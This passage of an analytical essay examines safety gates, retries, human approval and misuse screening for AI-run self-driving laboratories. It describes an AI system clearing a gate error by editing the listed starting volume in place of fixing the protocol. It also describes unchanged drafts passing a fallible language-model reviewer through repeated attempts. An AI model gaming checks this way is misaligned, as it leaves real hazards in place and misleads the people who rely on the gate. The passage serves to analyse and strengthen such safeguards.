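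The Toronto agent operated a real instrument that separates the chemicals in a sample and measures their masses. During the campaign, the software refused or deferred 12 of 465 tool calls. Six of those decisions depended on the state of the instrument or its queue at that moment: two requests clashed with another session, three were for samples already waiting, and one arrived when the queue was full. Later, the software refused another request because somebody was operating the instrument directly through the manufacturer's program. That person had not gone through the agent's system, so only a check of the instrument's actual status could reveal the conflict.

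Locks may leave a reserved instrument idle, and they can cause two protocols to deadlock. Zhang and colleagues propose reserving resources in an order that prevents deadlock. Even with rechecks, a lid can still close in the short interval between the recheck and the action. Physical interlocks on the device are the best protection during that interval.

### What retries do to the error rate

An AI system whose protocol fails the check will usually write another. These retries change how many faulty protocols run, even if the gate works equally well on every draft. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of the system's drafts are faulty, and that the gate catches 90% of these and raises no false alarms.

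Of 100 drafts, 70 are correct and pass. The gate rejects 27 of the 30 faulty drafts and accepts the other 3, so 3 of the 73 accepted protocols, or about 4.1%, are faulty. If the laboratory drops the rejected requests, it runs these 73 protocols. If the AI system instead writes new drafts until every request has an accepted protocol, the laboratory runs 100.

| | Rejected drafts dropped | Rejected drafts replaced |
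|---|---|---|
| Drafts written | 100 | about 137 |
| Correct runs | 70 | about 96 |
| Faulty runs | 3 | about 4 |

The increase is modest, and the laboratory also gets 26 more correct runs. Improving the gate makes more difference than limiting retries. If the gate caught 99% of faulty drafts, there would be only about 0.4 faulty runs per 100 accepted protocols.

This calculation assumes that each replacement is a fresh draft with the same chance of a fault. In practice, the AI system usually corrects the old draft using the gate's error messages, which leaves any faults the gate cannot detect. Suppose the system repairs every reported fault perfectly, but a tenth of the 27 rejected drafts also contain a fault that the gate cannot detect. About 2.7 faulty drafts will then pass after repair, which brings the total to 5.7 faulty runs instead of 4.

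A correction can also satisfy the gate without fixing the problem. If the tube needs 1,130 µL and the file lists 1,000 µL, the easiest way to clear the error is to change the number in the file. The protocol then passes, but the real tube still runs short. The gate should take starting volumes from the inventory or a sensor, where the AI system cannot edit them.

Repeated attempts are most dangerous when the gate can give different answers to the same draft, as a language model reviewer may. If the reviewer misses a particular fault 10% of the time and each attempt is independent, an unchanged draft with that fault has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A fixed rule that detects the fault would reject the draft every time, as long as the laboratory's state stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues include a limit on retries, and the Toronto software stopped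 three repeats of an identical request.

### What a person approves

*Safe-SDL* describes six levels of autonomy. At level 1 a person approves every step, at level 2 a person monitors continuously, and at level 3 the laboratory works alone inside its operating domain with somebody on standby. Level 5, full independence, is only theoretical. A laboratory would move from level 2 to level 3 after typically hundreds of operations without an incident, and would drop back automatically if an incident occurred.

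Hundreds of operations without an incident are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If 300 independent operations pass without an incident, the 95% upper confidence bound on the incident rate is still about 1%. At that rate, a laboratory that carries out 100 operations a day would average one incident a day. The record is also weak evidence about the safety of a new kind of experiment.

In Toronto, a researcher approves a whole campaign once, including its objective, measurement method, injection volume, number of injections and permitted samples. The agent then works without asking about each measurement. Its longest stretch without a message from the researcher was almost eight and a half hours, during which it submitted 13 samples and analyzed 16 results. Approving the campaign once is a sensible use of the researcher's time because the limits fit on one screen and software enforces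 them. But the limits have to stay fixed, and in this campaign somebody raised the injection limit outside the approval process. Liu and colleagues also report that nobody used the emergency stop, so its effect in a real run is untested.

Human approval is less reliable when protocols are long. *Safe-SDL* warns that too much routine information makes operators less attentive, and that oversight can become a formality. A reviewer who has approved 50 correct protocols in a row may not read the next one closely. In VERID's supervised runs, the operator's approval applied to the exact script that had passed the simulation, which at least prevents a later version from running under the same approval.

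### Enforceable rules or false assurance

The best argument for a gate is that it blocks a forbidden command even if the AI model overlooks the rule, misinterprets it or is pressured into breaking it. A safety officer can also read and change the gate's rules, such as a limit of 80 °C, but cannot do the same with what a language model has learned about flasks.

A gate also produces a log, and in Zhang and colleagues' design each entry links a proposed action to the readings at the time, the decision and the reason for it. After an accident, investigators could use the log to tell whether the AI system proposed something wrong, the gate let it through or the device failed. *Safe-SDL* specifies signed logs that nobody can alter, but someone with administrator access could still change the logs in the version Zhang and colleagues have built so far.

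The opposing argument is that people will read "approved" as "safe". The Toronto checks, for example, control which measurements reach the instrument, and Liu and colleagues describe them as "operational rather than chemical". They suggest adding a separate chemical-safety agent to assess hazards before a researcher approves the limits. Zhang and colleagues state that chemical, pressure and biological hazards outside their specification need other controls. A laboratory that replaced human review with a gate could become less safe.

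*Safe-SDL* argues that several independent layers would have to fail before anyone was harmed. But the layers offer less protection if they rely on the same information. Two checks that each catch 90% of faults will together catch 99% only if their misses are independent. If the inventory lists nitric acid as water, the compatibility rules, the digital twin and the test of the constraints will all accept the same dangerous mixture. A wrong coordinate in a configuration file, like the one in RABIT's trial, would give every layer that reads the file the same wrong position.

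The false-assurance argument is a good reason to limit what approval means, but not to do without a gate. A laboratory could attach to each approval a list of the hazards the gate tested for and the measurements it used. It could also plant known faults occasionally and count how many the gate stops. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that a period without accidents means little unless the gate has encountered hazards and stopped them.

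### Misuse

The constraints in an operating domain describe states of the laboratory, and a harmful experiment can satisfy all of them. Making a poison may require only ordinary temperatures, compatible reagents and an open lid at the right moment. BioScript's type check has the same limit, as does a schema that checks only the volumes in a design. The type check would accept a synthesis of a controlled drug. Preventing misuse requires separate screening of the materials, the product and the purpose.

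*Safe-SDL* proposes that the kernel enforce lists of permitted materials and block the making of controlled substances, even if someone has bypassed the AI model's safety training. The paper cites ChemCrow, an AI chemistry assistant that checks requests against lists of controlled chemicals and weapons precursors. Such lists are easy to enforce, but they don't cover new, unlisted substances or harmful products made from permitted ingredients.

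For biology, Delley and colleagues plan to track which liquids contain newly made DNA or RNA and send protocols involving those liquids for screening with tools such as SecureDNA. They want the screening to cover what a sequence does as well as what it resembles, because an AI-designed sequence could act like a dangerous one without looking much like it. VERID does not yet have this screening.

Even perfect screening of materials would not reveal a customer's purpose. A vaccine researcher and a poisoner might order the same toxin gene, and their protocols could be identical. The laboratory has to know who the customer is and why they want the experiment, and a person should decide doubtful cases. A customer could also divide the work among several laboratories so that each receives a harmless-looking part. No single laboratory's gate would detect this unless the laboratories shared their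 records.
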